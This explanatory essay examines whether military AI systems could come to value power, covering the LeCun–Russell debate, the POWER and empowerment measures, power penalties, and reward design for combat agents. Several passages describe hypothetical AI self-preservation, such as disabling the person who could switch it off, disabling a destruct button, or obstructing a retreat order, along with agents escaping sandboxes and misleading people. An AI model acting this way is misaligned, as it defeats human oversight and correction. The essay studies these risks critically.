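# Can an AI be programmed to value power? Designed and unplanned power-seeking in military systems

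## What it would mean for an AI to value power

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means behaviour by which a system gains or keeps the ability to determine what happens. Power-seeking is designed when makers or users deliberately include power in the system's goal. It is unplanned when nobody specified it, but power turned out to be useful for some other goal or training left the system valuing power for its own sake. Military systems raise both possibilities, since armed forces want an advantage over their opponents and may include that aim in the task they give a machine.

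Suppose a commander gives the system directing a brigade's drones a single goal, to control the battlefield. The commander has deliberately made power part of the goal, but the order doesn't specify what counts as control, how long it should last, who should hold it, or how the system represents the goal.

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. The commander's might count the map squares that friendly forces hold at dusk. A reward function scores a learning system during training for what it does or brings about, such as one point for each simulated exercise that ends with the ridge in friendly hands. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which a system chooses its action in each situation. For example, a network might take in a radar picture and turn a drone left.

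A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a further goal. If a military machine's final goal is to control a valley, capturing a fuel depot there is an instrumental goal. For the government that sent the machine, controlling the valley is only instrumental, perhaps to getting a border treaty. Once the government has its treaty, it will give up the valley, but the machine will have no reason to.

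### Three senses of power

"Power" can mean the ability to reach one's goals, whatever they are. Money, fuel, time and staying switched on all add to this ability. Power can also mean control over other agents, so that they do what they otherwise would not. A third meaning is superior fighting strength. These often go together, but a clerk who signs travel permits can control other people without weapons, and an air force can dominate the airspace over a population that ignores its orders.

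Official military definitions show that power in the sense of fighting strength is narrow and does not involve governing anybody. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) places control of the air on a scale from parity through superiority to supremacy. A force has air superiority when it can operate at a given time and place "without prohibitive interference from air and missile threats". It has air supremacy when the enemy is "incapable of effective interference" in the area of operations. Either condition may be limited to one area, one band of altitude or a few hours, and even supremacy allows some interference if the force can easily counter it. An earlier advisory, the U.S. Air Force's *Control of the Air* (2017), adds that a commander short of resources may control the air against only some threats, such as aircraft but not ballistic missiles.

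Under the doctrine, commanders should also work out the minimum level of control that the mission requires and assign only as much effort as that takes. A utility function that counts map squares has no such stopping point, because one more square is always better. A designer could add one by giving full marks once enemy interference falls below the prohibitive level and nothing for going further. This would help only partly, because a system that maximises its expected score would still have a reason to make full marks more certain, for example by gaining extra strength.

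The U.S. Air Force treats control of the air as a means of giving the rest of the force freedom of action, which is power in the first sense. An agent whose only goal is to control the air can still have reasons to act on the ground. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, Egyptian missile batteries in the Sinai kept the Israeli Air Force from carrying out its missions, and manoeuvre in the air and on the ground largely stopped for 48 hours. Israel broke the stalemate by sending infantry against the batteries.

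### The system's power and its principal's

"Control of the battlefield" could mean control by the AI system itself or by its principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. If the principal is a brigade, one utility function might count the squares the brigade holds, while another counts the squares in which the system's own drones can act unhindered. Both would lead to the same moves for most of a battle, so an observer could not easily tell which one the system was using.

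The difference between the two scores matters when the commander wants to replace the system. A system scored on the squares its brigade holds loses nothing by shutting down if its successor holds them equally well, whereas a system scored on its own reach loses everything its score counts.

A system that aims at its principal's power can still have a reason to disobey. If the commander orders a retreat, carrying it out would lower the brigade's count of squares, so a system built to maximise that count has a reason to obstruct the commander. The commander's power in the broad sense includes the ability to change the order, which the count leaves out.

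### Three ways of giving a system a goal

Designers can write the goal in code and have a planner maximise it. Yann LeCun describes such a planner in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Its world model predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. The user specifies a target state, and an optimisation procedure searches for a sequence of actions that leads there. The goal that guides this search is a formula an engineer can read.

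Combat programs trained in simulators get their aims differently, through training by reward. In a game such as Go, as LeCun and Manyika discuss, the program plays to the end before it learns whether its moves were any good, and reinforcement learning then uses the result to correct its estimates of the earlier positions. Training produces a policy that can run without the reward function. An engineer who inspects the reward function can therefore see what the designers scored, but not necessarily what the network ended up pursuing.

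The third way is a written instruction. A forum essay, *Fetch The Coffee!*, contrasts two imaginary robots to show how much this changes. The "Javan Roomba" is a cup-holder on wheels whose programmers have settled nearly every question in advance, and it is built so that it can't freeze the coffee to avoid spills. The "Promethean Servant" receives an English sentence and has to work out whose coffee to fetch, how much, and by what route. Its built-in objective is something like fulfilling requests, and it forms the goal of fetching coffee when it receives the instruction.

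The essay concludes, hopefully, that some safeguards might come with general intelligence, because a machine clever enough to infer that nobody wants their coffee brought by way of Timbuktu would probably also infer that nobody wants a person killed for it. A commenter replied that the danger lies in the higher objective. A machine that maximises fulfilled requests might handle the coffee perfectly and still do terrible things to secure a supply of easy requests. The hopeful argument is even weaker on a battlefield, where the instruction may well include killing, so the machine can't assume that its user wants nobody hurt. It has to infer which people it may harm and how much other damage is acceptable, and a short order may contain little information about either.

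### The 2019 dispute

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, that a machine would not come to seek power if nobody had put power into its goal. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two were linked in the evolution of primates. In their view, intelligence is only a means to a goal, and machines never went through the natural selection that gave animals the goal of survival. They added that female elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies while males fight for dominance, which suggests that the drive has more to do with testosterone than with brains.

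The elephants are decent evidence that intelligence can exist without domination, but they don't show that evolution is the only source of a survival drive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described another source in the comments on LeCun's Facebook post, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

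Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects rewards on the way. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. (The robot does not disable its own off-switch. It disables the person who might use it.)

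Let the coffee be worth 1 and everything else 0, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. If the robot ignores the human, its expected value is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button to prevent the shutdown, and pressing has no downside, its expected value is 1. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero, even though nobody has programmed in hatred or a survival instinct.

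Zador objected that killing people carries risks of its own, because humans might retaliate or build "protector robots" to stop such machines. If retaliation stops the robot with probability *r*, the value of pressing the button is 1 − *r*, and the robot presses it only when *r* is smaller than *p*. LeCun's main objection was that a competent designer would put safeguards into the objective. A safeguard that imposes a penalty of size *d* likewise reduces the value of pressing, to 1 − *d*, and the robot leaves the button alone as long as *d* is larger than *p*.

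Both objections are sound as far as they go, and Russell's first answer, that pressing was optimal in the model as he had defined it, didn't really answer them. His argument about what a penalty leaves out was better. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off-switch and spare the humans. Russell pointed out that designers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off, and a penalty on one button wouldn't stop the robot from using a force field. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

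LeCun also replied that the robot's interest in survival ends once the coffee arrives. That is true of coffee but much less true of the commander's order, because the U.S. Air Force says the counterair mission is to "attain and maintain" control, and maintaining control has no natural end. LeCun did say that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, but control of a battlefield is an open-ended objective that a military has ordinary reasons to want.

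He also held that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. Russell's model has no such discount, because a step counts for exactly as much as it adds to the chance of getting coffee. The claim still has some merit, since an instrumental goal lapses when it stops being useful and a final goal does not. A machine built to value power for its own sake would therefore go on valuing it even when it served no other goal.

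The two sides disagreed less about weapons than the article's title suggests. The Scientific American article says that AI "can (and almost certainly will) be weaponized", and it imagines a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots under human command. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, LeCun added that a second machine, designed only to neutralise a rogue one, would win every time if it had similar computing resources. Russell called Zador's version of this idea terrifying. Yoshua Bengio took Russell to mean that an armed guardian could have a faulty goal too. LeCun answered that such machines would be more like police, with jurisdiction over AI systems and not over people. But that limit would have to be part of the guardian's objective, so the proposal depends on people's ability to write objectives correctly, which was already in dispute.

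LeCun's comment on deliberate design bears most directly on the commander: "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since it was caused by companies that set out to make a profit. Even if LeCun is right, his claim does not rule out danger from a machine whose makers do write domination into its goal. He and Zador thought that doing so would be foolish, but that does not make it impossible. Bengio doubted human restraint, and wrote that somebody greedy for power might unleash a dangerous system, which would not need to be superintelligent.

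The argument stayed unresolved partly because nobody specified which probability was in dispute. It could be the probability that seeking power is the best course, given a particular environment and some belief about which objectives designers are likely to choose, or the probability that training produces a policy that seeks power. Russell's example proves only that the first probability is above zero. Zador guessed that killing humans would be optimal in almost no scenarios, but he had no calculation to support this. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved theorems about the first probability.

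LeCun has not changed his mind. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he dismissed worries about a run of incidents that included OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do," he said, blaming badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He may be right about the sandboxes, but capable engineers had evidently left out a safeguard. And agents that do as they are asked and end up inside another company's systems are closer to Russell's coffee robot than to a machine with a drive to dominate.

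In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That argument weakens as AI becomes more able. He had made a related argument in 2019, that developers trained systems in advance, that the systems then carried out the task without regard to the objective, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that invents new strategies in the real world to meet an objective. His company now works on part of that design. At the Seoul event he also argued that any system that acts must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions, because otherwise nobody can make sure that it acts safely (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). The same ability would let a planner foresee that a human is about to switch it off, and its response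 would depend on the objective that its designers had written.

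## Formulas that measure power and can serve as a goal

An order to control the battlefield doesn't give a machine a specific quantity to increase. Researchers have found at least two ways to measure power, in the broad sense of an ability to reach one's goals. POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. A designer can use either measure in a utility or reward function, and researchers have already built simulated agents that maximise only empowerment.

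### POWER

Suppose a robot lives in a world of six places. From the start it must move to A or B. A is a dead end, where it stays for good. At B it can stay for any length of time or move to C, D or E, which are also dead ends. Nobody yet knows what the robot's goal will be, so each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each reward independent of the others.

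*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) begins with the optimal value of a state, V∗(s), which is the most reward that an agent with one particular goal could collect from that state onwards. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size, and a reward two steps away for 81%.

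At a dead end, the robot collects the same reward at every step, 1/2 on average. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … add up to 10, so the average optimal value there is 5. At B, the robot first collects B's reward, again 1/2 on average. It then goes to the best of the four places open to it, B included, and stays there. The chance that the best of four random rewards lies below some number *x* is *x* to the fourth power, so the average best reward is 4/5. The remaining steps have a total weight of 9, so the average optimal value at B is 1/2 + 9 × 4/5, or 7.7.

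Turner and colleagues make two corrections to this average. They subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. They also multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. The result is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V∗(s) − R(s)].

With γ at 0.9, the multiplier is 1/9, so POWER is (7.7 − 0.5)/9 = 4/5 at B and (5 − 0.5)/9 = 1/2 at each dead end. Any other discount factor gives the same two values, which are the average reward per step that the robot could get from the next step on.

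At the start, POWER depends on the discount factor. A very impatient robot considers only the next step, where it can choose the better of A and B, for an average reward of 2/3. A very patient robot can reach the best of all five places in the long run, for an average reward of 5/6.

POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If the robot's only possible goal is to stand at A, A has a POWER of 1 and B has a POWER of 0, even though B has more exits. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a distribution of goals that gives a dead end the highest POWER in its world. The designer of a machine that maximises POWER therefore has to decide which goals to include, and a list of military tasks would give different numbers from a list of hospital tasks.

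They also prove that POWER hardly changes between two states if the agent can step back and forth between them. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent that maximised POWER would therefore gain or lose little from any single move it could immediately undo, whereas blowing up a bridge could raise or lower its POWER much more.

### Empowerment

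Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, using Claude Shannon's theory of communication. They treated an agent's action as the message sent and the later state of the world as the message received. If the state shows exactly which action the agent took, the message has arrived intact. Each action then leads to a separate set of possible states, and the agent has full control over which set occurs.

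Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, build the measure up from entropy, the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. Entropy is minus the sum of p × log p over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the entropy of the later state minus the entropy that remains once the action is known. Its highest possible value, over all ways of dividing probability among the actions, is the channel capacity, and this is the agent's empowerment:

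empowerment = the maximum of [H(later state) − H(later state, given the action)].

At B, the maximum comes from choosing all four actions equally often. The entropy of the next place is then 2 bits, and knowing the action removes all of it, so B has a one-step empowerment of 2 bits. At a dead end, every action has the same result and empowerment is 0. If an enemy jams the robot's controls at B, so that every command sends it to one of the four places at random, empowerment also drops to 0. The next place still has an entropy of 2 bits, but knowing the command no longer removes any of it. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes empowerment as combining the variety of outcomes with their controllability.

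The maximisation matters when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chose all 100 equally often, the mutual information would be less than a tenth of a bit. Its empowerment is one bit, because it could choose the last action half the time.

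The result also depends on the number of steps. After one step from the start, the robot can be in two places, which gives 1 bit. After two steps, it can be in any of five, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

| Place | POWER | One-step empowerment | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2/3 to 5/6, rising with patience | 1 bit | 2.3 bits |
| B | 4/5 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A, C, D and E | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

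### The same state as a means and as an end

If the robot has an ordinary goal, with a reward of 1 for every step at D and nothing elsewhere, it enters B, moves straight on to D and stays there. Its POWER falls from 4/5 to 1/2 and its empowerment from 2 bits to 0, but these losses don't reduce its reward, because it needed B only to reach D.

If the robot's reward at each step is the POWER of the place where it stands, it gets 4/5 per step at B and only 1/2 at any place it could move to, so it stays at B forever. A reward equal to one-step empowerment has the same effect. The robot keeps all its options and never uses one. This becomes a problem when somebody wants to send it to D, because it would lose 3/10 of a point every step from then on and so has a reason to resist.

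### What empowerment-driven agents have done

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment on three balancing problems, without any reward for balancing. In the first, a pole hangs from a motor that is too weak to lift it in one swing. At each step, the program predicted the state each available action would lead to, estimated that state's empowerment and took the action with the highest estimate. It swung the pole back and forth, drove it upright and kept it there. It behaved nearly the same as an optimal controller explicitly instructed to get the pole upright as fast as possible.

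The same rule kept a simulated bicycle from falling for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles. A fallen bicycle ends up in the same state whatever the rider does, so its empowerment is 0 and the program avoids falling. The rule also made a two-part robot built like a gymnast on a bar swing itself into a handstand and hold it.

These results are impressive for a reward that doesn't include balance, but other features of the experiments also helped. One of the gymnast's three actions came from a controller that engineers had designed for balancing near the handstand. The researchers also chose the time horizon and the amount of added noise by trial and error. And in all three problems the obvious goal was to avoid a state from which nothing more could happen, which is the kind of problem where they expected empowerment to work best.

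Salge and colleagues put agents into a world of blocks modelled loosely on the game Minecraft. The agents could walk, pick up blocks and put them down. Each agent always moved towards the state from which it could reach the most locations within 15 steps. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug a pit and used the blocks to build stairs. An agent that could fly removed blocks in its way. One that could do neither mostly stayed where it was, because a hole would have trapped it.

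In a second experiment, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the world, and touching the lava would kill it. The agent usually placed a block over the stream and crossed. Its only goal was to have options, with no penalty for dying and no target on the far side. Survival was instrumental to that goal because a dead agent can't influence anything and so has no empowerment. Crossing helped because it gave the agent access to more places. In a third experiment, the lava spread, and different runs ended with the agent on an island it had built, in tunnels it had dug, or behind a dam and a trench.

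An agent may also find easier ways to raise its score. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an empowerment-driven agent can get stuck on a switch with many settings, because every setting is a distinct and predictable outcome. It could also fill a notebook with random symbols. Two agents could raise each other's scores by exchanging meaningless messages, as long as each replied predictably. Empowerment counts a bit of control over a light switch the same as a bit of control over an air defence battery, so an empowerment-driven weapon might well waste its time on trivial things. Belikov proposes making every action use energy and letting control become unreliable when energy runs low, so that the agent has to stop and recharge. But this also gives it an instrumental reason to secure fuel.

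### What the measure costs to compute

In a world without chance events, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Counting those states still takes a lot of computation, because an agent with 12 actions, like the climbing agent, has about 15 quadrillion (12^15) possible sequences of 15 actions. Salge and colleagues tried 1,000 random sequences for each estimate and counted the different locations where they ended. This sample misses places that only a few sequences reach, so the estimate is too low. The error was useful in that it made the agent prefer places it could reach by several routes. The randomness also helped the agent leave positions where every next step looked worse.

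When outcomes are uncertain, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best probabilities for the actions by adjusting them repeatedly. It starts with equal probabilities and then raises those of the actions whose results are most distinctive. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of action sequences. They kept that number to 125 for the pole and 243 for the gymnast by looking only three or five decisions ahead and, in the longer problems, holding each action for several moments.

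Larger systems need a learned approximation. Belikov describes one that uses an inverse model, a network that predicts which action the agent took from the states before and after it. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the true action, minus the logarithm of the policy's probability of choosing that action. At B, a policy that picks each action a quarter of the time earns log 1 − log 1/4, or 2 bits, because the new place reveals which action the agent took. At a dead end with four useless buttons, the network can only assign each button a probability of 1/4, so the reward is log 1/4 − log 1/4, or 0. On average, this reward never exceeds the true empowerment, and it gets closer as the network and the policy improve.

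Adding up one-step rewards can still miss control that depends on several actions together. In Belikov's example, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and a final signal shows whether the two choices differed. If the agent forgets its first choice, neither choice alone gives any information about the signal, but the two together determine it. With continuous actions, empowerment can become infinite if there is no noise, and an agent can raise its score by taking larger actions if their size is not limited. An engineer therefore has to set the noise and the limits, and the resulting measure of power depends on both.

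### Does a universal agent value power for its own sake?

All these agents sought power because somebody had made it their reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that a very general learner would seek power even without that reward. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. A variant, Self-AIXI, replaces AIXI's endless planning with learning. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, uses the mixture to predict its own future actions, and estimates how much reward those actions would bring.

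To that estimate, Hayashi and Takahashi's version adds a term with weight λ that pushes the learned mixture towards the optimal policy. The term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They then rearrange the formula for variational empowerment, the kind of learned approximation just described, and obtain

variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence between the optimal and the learned policy.

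As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks and variational empowerment rises. The researchers conclude that power-seeking is more than a means to reward and can follow directly from an internal drive to keep options open.

The small world can test this conclusion. If A carries a reward of 1 and every other place carries 0, the optimal policy is to enter A at once. As Self-AIXI learns, its policy approaches the optimal one, the divergence falls to 0, and variational empowerment, measured from the start, reaches its maximum in the sense of the equation. But the agent is now in a dead end, where its empowerment is 0. Learning removed the divergence without leading the agent to a place where it had more control.

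This follows from how Hayashi and Takahashi derive the divergence term. In ordinary variational empowerment, the network guesses the action after seeing the outcome. They replace that network with policies, which choose the action before the outcome. The divergence then measures how well the agent imitates the optimal policy, and if that policy gives up options, a good imitator will too. They also note that setting λ to 0 recovers the original Self-AIXI, which has no such term, and that the term approaches zero as the agent's experience grows without limit. They ran no experiments.

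Their example of a drive for power is an agent that chooses the region with more possible actions when two regions offer the same immediate reward. An agent with an explicit bonus for empowerment would make that choice, but the bonus would be part of its goal, so the power-seeking would be designed. Kiefer finds a similar limit in a related theory, active inference, in which agents act to make their observations match their expectations. Its objective comes close to empowerment when the agent has no preferences about outcomes, but preferences can make the objective differ from empowerment.

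### Penalising an agent's power, or rewarding a person's

An objective can also subtract a measure of power. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, worried that designers would get a reward function wrong and correct it too late. Their example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment before anybody notices the mistake. They wanted the agent to do its task while preserving its ability to pursue other goals, since one of those goals might turn out to be the right one.

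The designer supplies the main reward and a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each auxiliary function, the agent calculates how much a proposed action would change how well it could do, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. It adds up the sizes of these changes, adjusts for scale, multiplies by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its main reward. The robot at B incurs no penalty for waiting. If it moves to C, it can no longer satisfy goals at B, D and E, so it will go only if the reward at C makes up for the penalty. Surprisingly, auxiliary rewards that Turner and his co-authors generated at random were enough to produce cautious and effective behaviour.

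Because the penalty counts changes in either direction, it also discourages an agent from gaining power. Staying switched on helps with almost any auxiliary goal, so Russell's coffee robot would incur the penalty both for disabling the human and for building a force field, even if nobody had listed those actions in advance. Turner developed the method further in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which treats writing a reward function as a repeated game where the designer can correct the function after each round.

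*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three weaknesses of the original method. The agent must know the best it could do for every auxiliary goal, designers have no principled way to choose λ, and the method doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the agent will still do something unacceptable. The paper's method accepts other kinds of score and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Choosing λ would be especially difficult for weapons because they are meant to make large, irreversible changes, so a weight high enough to prevent a power grab might also stop the weapon from carrying out its mission.

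Other researchers reward an AI for increasing someone else's power. An assistant that raises a person's empowerment doesn't have to know what the person wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how such an assistant affects a bystander. In small grid worlds, a simulated user and a bystander walked towards their own goals while an assistant, rewarded only for the user's empowerment, moved boxes. In 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, it left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have. Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander shut in a corner because letting it out didn't increase the user's empowerment.

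When assistants could also freeze the bystander for three steps, one that worked out the user's goal and pursued it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for one that maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance to remove, while the empowerment-maximising one had already allowed for them. They also tried rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's success.

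A simple sum of people's power can still favour those who already have the most. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective that resists concentration of power. They consider the goals a person could reach, given realistic mistakes, and square each probability of success before adding, so that reliable options count for more. The base-2 logarithm of the total gives the person's power in bits. Two certain options total 2, which gives 1 bit, while four options that each succeed half the time total 4 × 1/4 = 1, which gives 0 bits.

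*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a later version of their formula from a list of axioms. This version combines individuals' power so that losses to the people with the least power count most. At one setting of the formula, total power is 0 when two people have 1 bit each, and about −0.3 when one has 2 bits and the other has none. At that setting, no gain for one person, however large, makes up for taking away the other's last bit.

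Heitzig and Potham calculate how an AI system with this objective would behave in simple models. It would ask people to confirm an order that might be a mistake, and would eventually obey. If the chance of human error were 10%, for instance, it would ask once. It would usually let people pause it, but for most settings of the model it would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. So Russell's problem arises even when the goal is other people's power. They also expect that such a system might inadvertently gain more power than it gives, for example through research findings that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. These predictions come from theory, so the approach needs independent tests designed to make it fail.

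### Other people and lawful authority

When POWER and empowerment measure an agent's own power, they treat other people as part of the environment. Both numbers are the same whether D is a village or an empty hill. In Salge and colleagues' block world, the climbing agent's finished stairs gave it more empowerment than they would have given an agent that flew or one that couldn't climb. The stairs' lower value to those other agents would not have affected its decisions, because its score didn't include anyone else's options.

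People can add to an agent's empowerment by doing what it tells them. Belikov notes that communication extends an agent's range of actions, because the agent can bring about results through others. Its score is higher if people respond predictably, with a different action for each message, and lower if they make up their own minds, because that adds uncertainty. An agent with empowerment as its final goal would therefore have a reason to prefer obedient people to independent ones, although its formula contains no term for dominance. A designer who wanted dominance could add it directly by subtracting an opponent's empowerment from the agent's own. Rewards in war games can do something similar with less computation by comparing the strength of the two sides.

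Neither measure accounts for legitimate authority. A system's empowerment falls to 0 whether its commander lawfully switches it off or an enemy shoots it down. A system that takes fuel without permission gains as many options as one that receives the same fuel from its quartermaster. To treat these cases differently, a designer would have to add a description of who may give orders and within what limits.

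Objectives that reward human power don't supply that description either. Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom of anonymity, under which total power depends on how much each person has, not on who they are. This is a sensible safeguard against favouritism, but it also means that a general, a mutineer and an enemy soldier count equally, and that the objective doesn't specifically reward keeping a government in control of its army. Heitzig and Potham leave for later study the power of some people over others, which is largely what military command consists of.

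## How combat programs are rewarded for gaining the upper hand

Engineers who train combat programs reward things that a simulator can easily count, such as damage, captured ground or a good firing position. They rarely use measures as general as POWER or empowerment. Most reward strength as well as victory, because victory comes too late and too rarely for an untrained program to learn from it alone. Depending on the formula, the extra reward can leave the program's best strategy unchanged or encourage the program to prolong the war indefinitely.

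### Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent

In 2020 DARPA, the U.S. military's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's entry. Each one-on-one fight lasted at most 300 seconds. An aircraft did damage whenever it held its opponent inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, with more damage at shorter range. It won when the opponent ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet.

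The simulator's reward counted only damage, which required getting another aircraft into a narrow cone. An untrained program almost never does this, so it could fly for a very long time without earning a point. The Lockheed Martin team therefore used reward shaping, adding intermediate rewards to help a system learn when the real reward is rare. With advice from fighter pilots, they trained three policies on different mixtures of rewards, then a fourth to choose among them.

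One of the three aimed for what pilots call the control zone, a cone behind the opponent's tail. From there, an aircraft has an advantage that the opponent can do nothing to take away. This policy's reward was the sum of six terms:

| Term | Points at each decision |
|---|---|
| Position | From +1 (directly behind the opponent and pointing at it) to −1 (directly in front of its nose) |
| Closing speed | Positive when catching up from behind |
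| Opponent in the gunsight | Up to +3 |
| Own aircraft in the opponent's gunsight | Down to −3 |
| Altitude | Down to −4, starting at about 1,400 feet |
| Distance | Down to −2 for getting too close from behind |

The other two policies were shooters. Their reward replaced the position term with a penalty for pointing away from the opponent. The penalty did not depend on which way the opponent was facing, so they learned to attack from any side, including head-on. One earned more for shots at close range, while the other earned the same at almost any range.

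The policies used a discount factor of 0.99, so the weights on successive rewards add up to 100, giving a horizon of roughly 100 decisions. The three flying policies made 50 decisions a second, so their horizon was about 2 seconds. The policy that chose among them made ten a second, so its horizon was about 10 seconds. At the start of a fight, what might happen after 300 seconds had no noticeable weight for any of the four policies.

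The extra terms seem to have helped. The choosing policy trained on gunsight rewards alone won 91 more fights than it lost in 300 tests. Two versions that also had the pointing and altitude terms finished 119 and 126 ahead, although they had trained from a somewhat different mix of starting positions. The version that Lockheed Martin entered in the final, which also had these terms, was 134 ahead.

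The program came second in the tournament, behind an agent from the company Heron Systems. It also beat a graduate of the U.S. Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, taking aggressive shots from the front and side and exploiting the pilot's mistakes. The simulator gave the program a large advantage by supplying the opponent's position, speed and health at every moment, without sensor noise.

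### From the simulator to real aircraft

Programs of this kind have since flown real fighters. In 2023, an AI system flew the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, in a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot (InternetUA, *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань*, 2026). Pilots stayed on board for safety. The following year, an AI-controlled F-16 carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024).

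In 2026, the tests expanded beyond dogfights and a single experimental aircraft. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a conversion kit, under human supervision. D'Urso (2026) reported in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that AI agents on the X-62A also carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights. These agents found their targets with an infrared sensor, without the perfect information available in the AlphaDogfight simulator. Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that one target was a T-38 jet.

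By September, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA was preparing to move on to combat at longer distances, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Four of the first CCAs are now in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

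Research papers on simulated combat are more useful than flight tests for learning how a program was rewarded, because the papers include the reward formulas. A flight test shows how the program behaves, but several different rewards could have produced the same turn or intercept.

### What newer simulators reward

*TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) rewards a team for improving its health relative to the enemy's. The simulator averages the remaining health of each team's units, as a share of the maximum, and subtracts the enemy's average from the team's own. The reward at each step is the change in this difference. If the enemy loses 40% of its health in an exchange of fire and the team loses 10%, the reward is 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3. Winning adds 1 to the reward and losing subtracts 1.

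Lee and his co-authors found that the penalty for losing often made agents avoid combat, so they count a tie as a defeat for the trained team. They designed TABX for research on teamwork and discourage anyone from treating its results as evidence about real military systems. Their caution seems fair because at least one of its units, a mammoth, has no counterpart in a real military.

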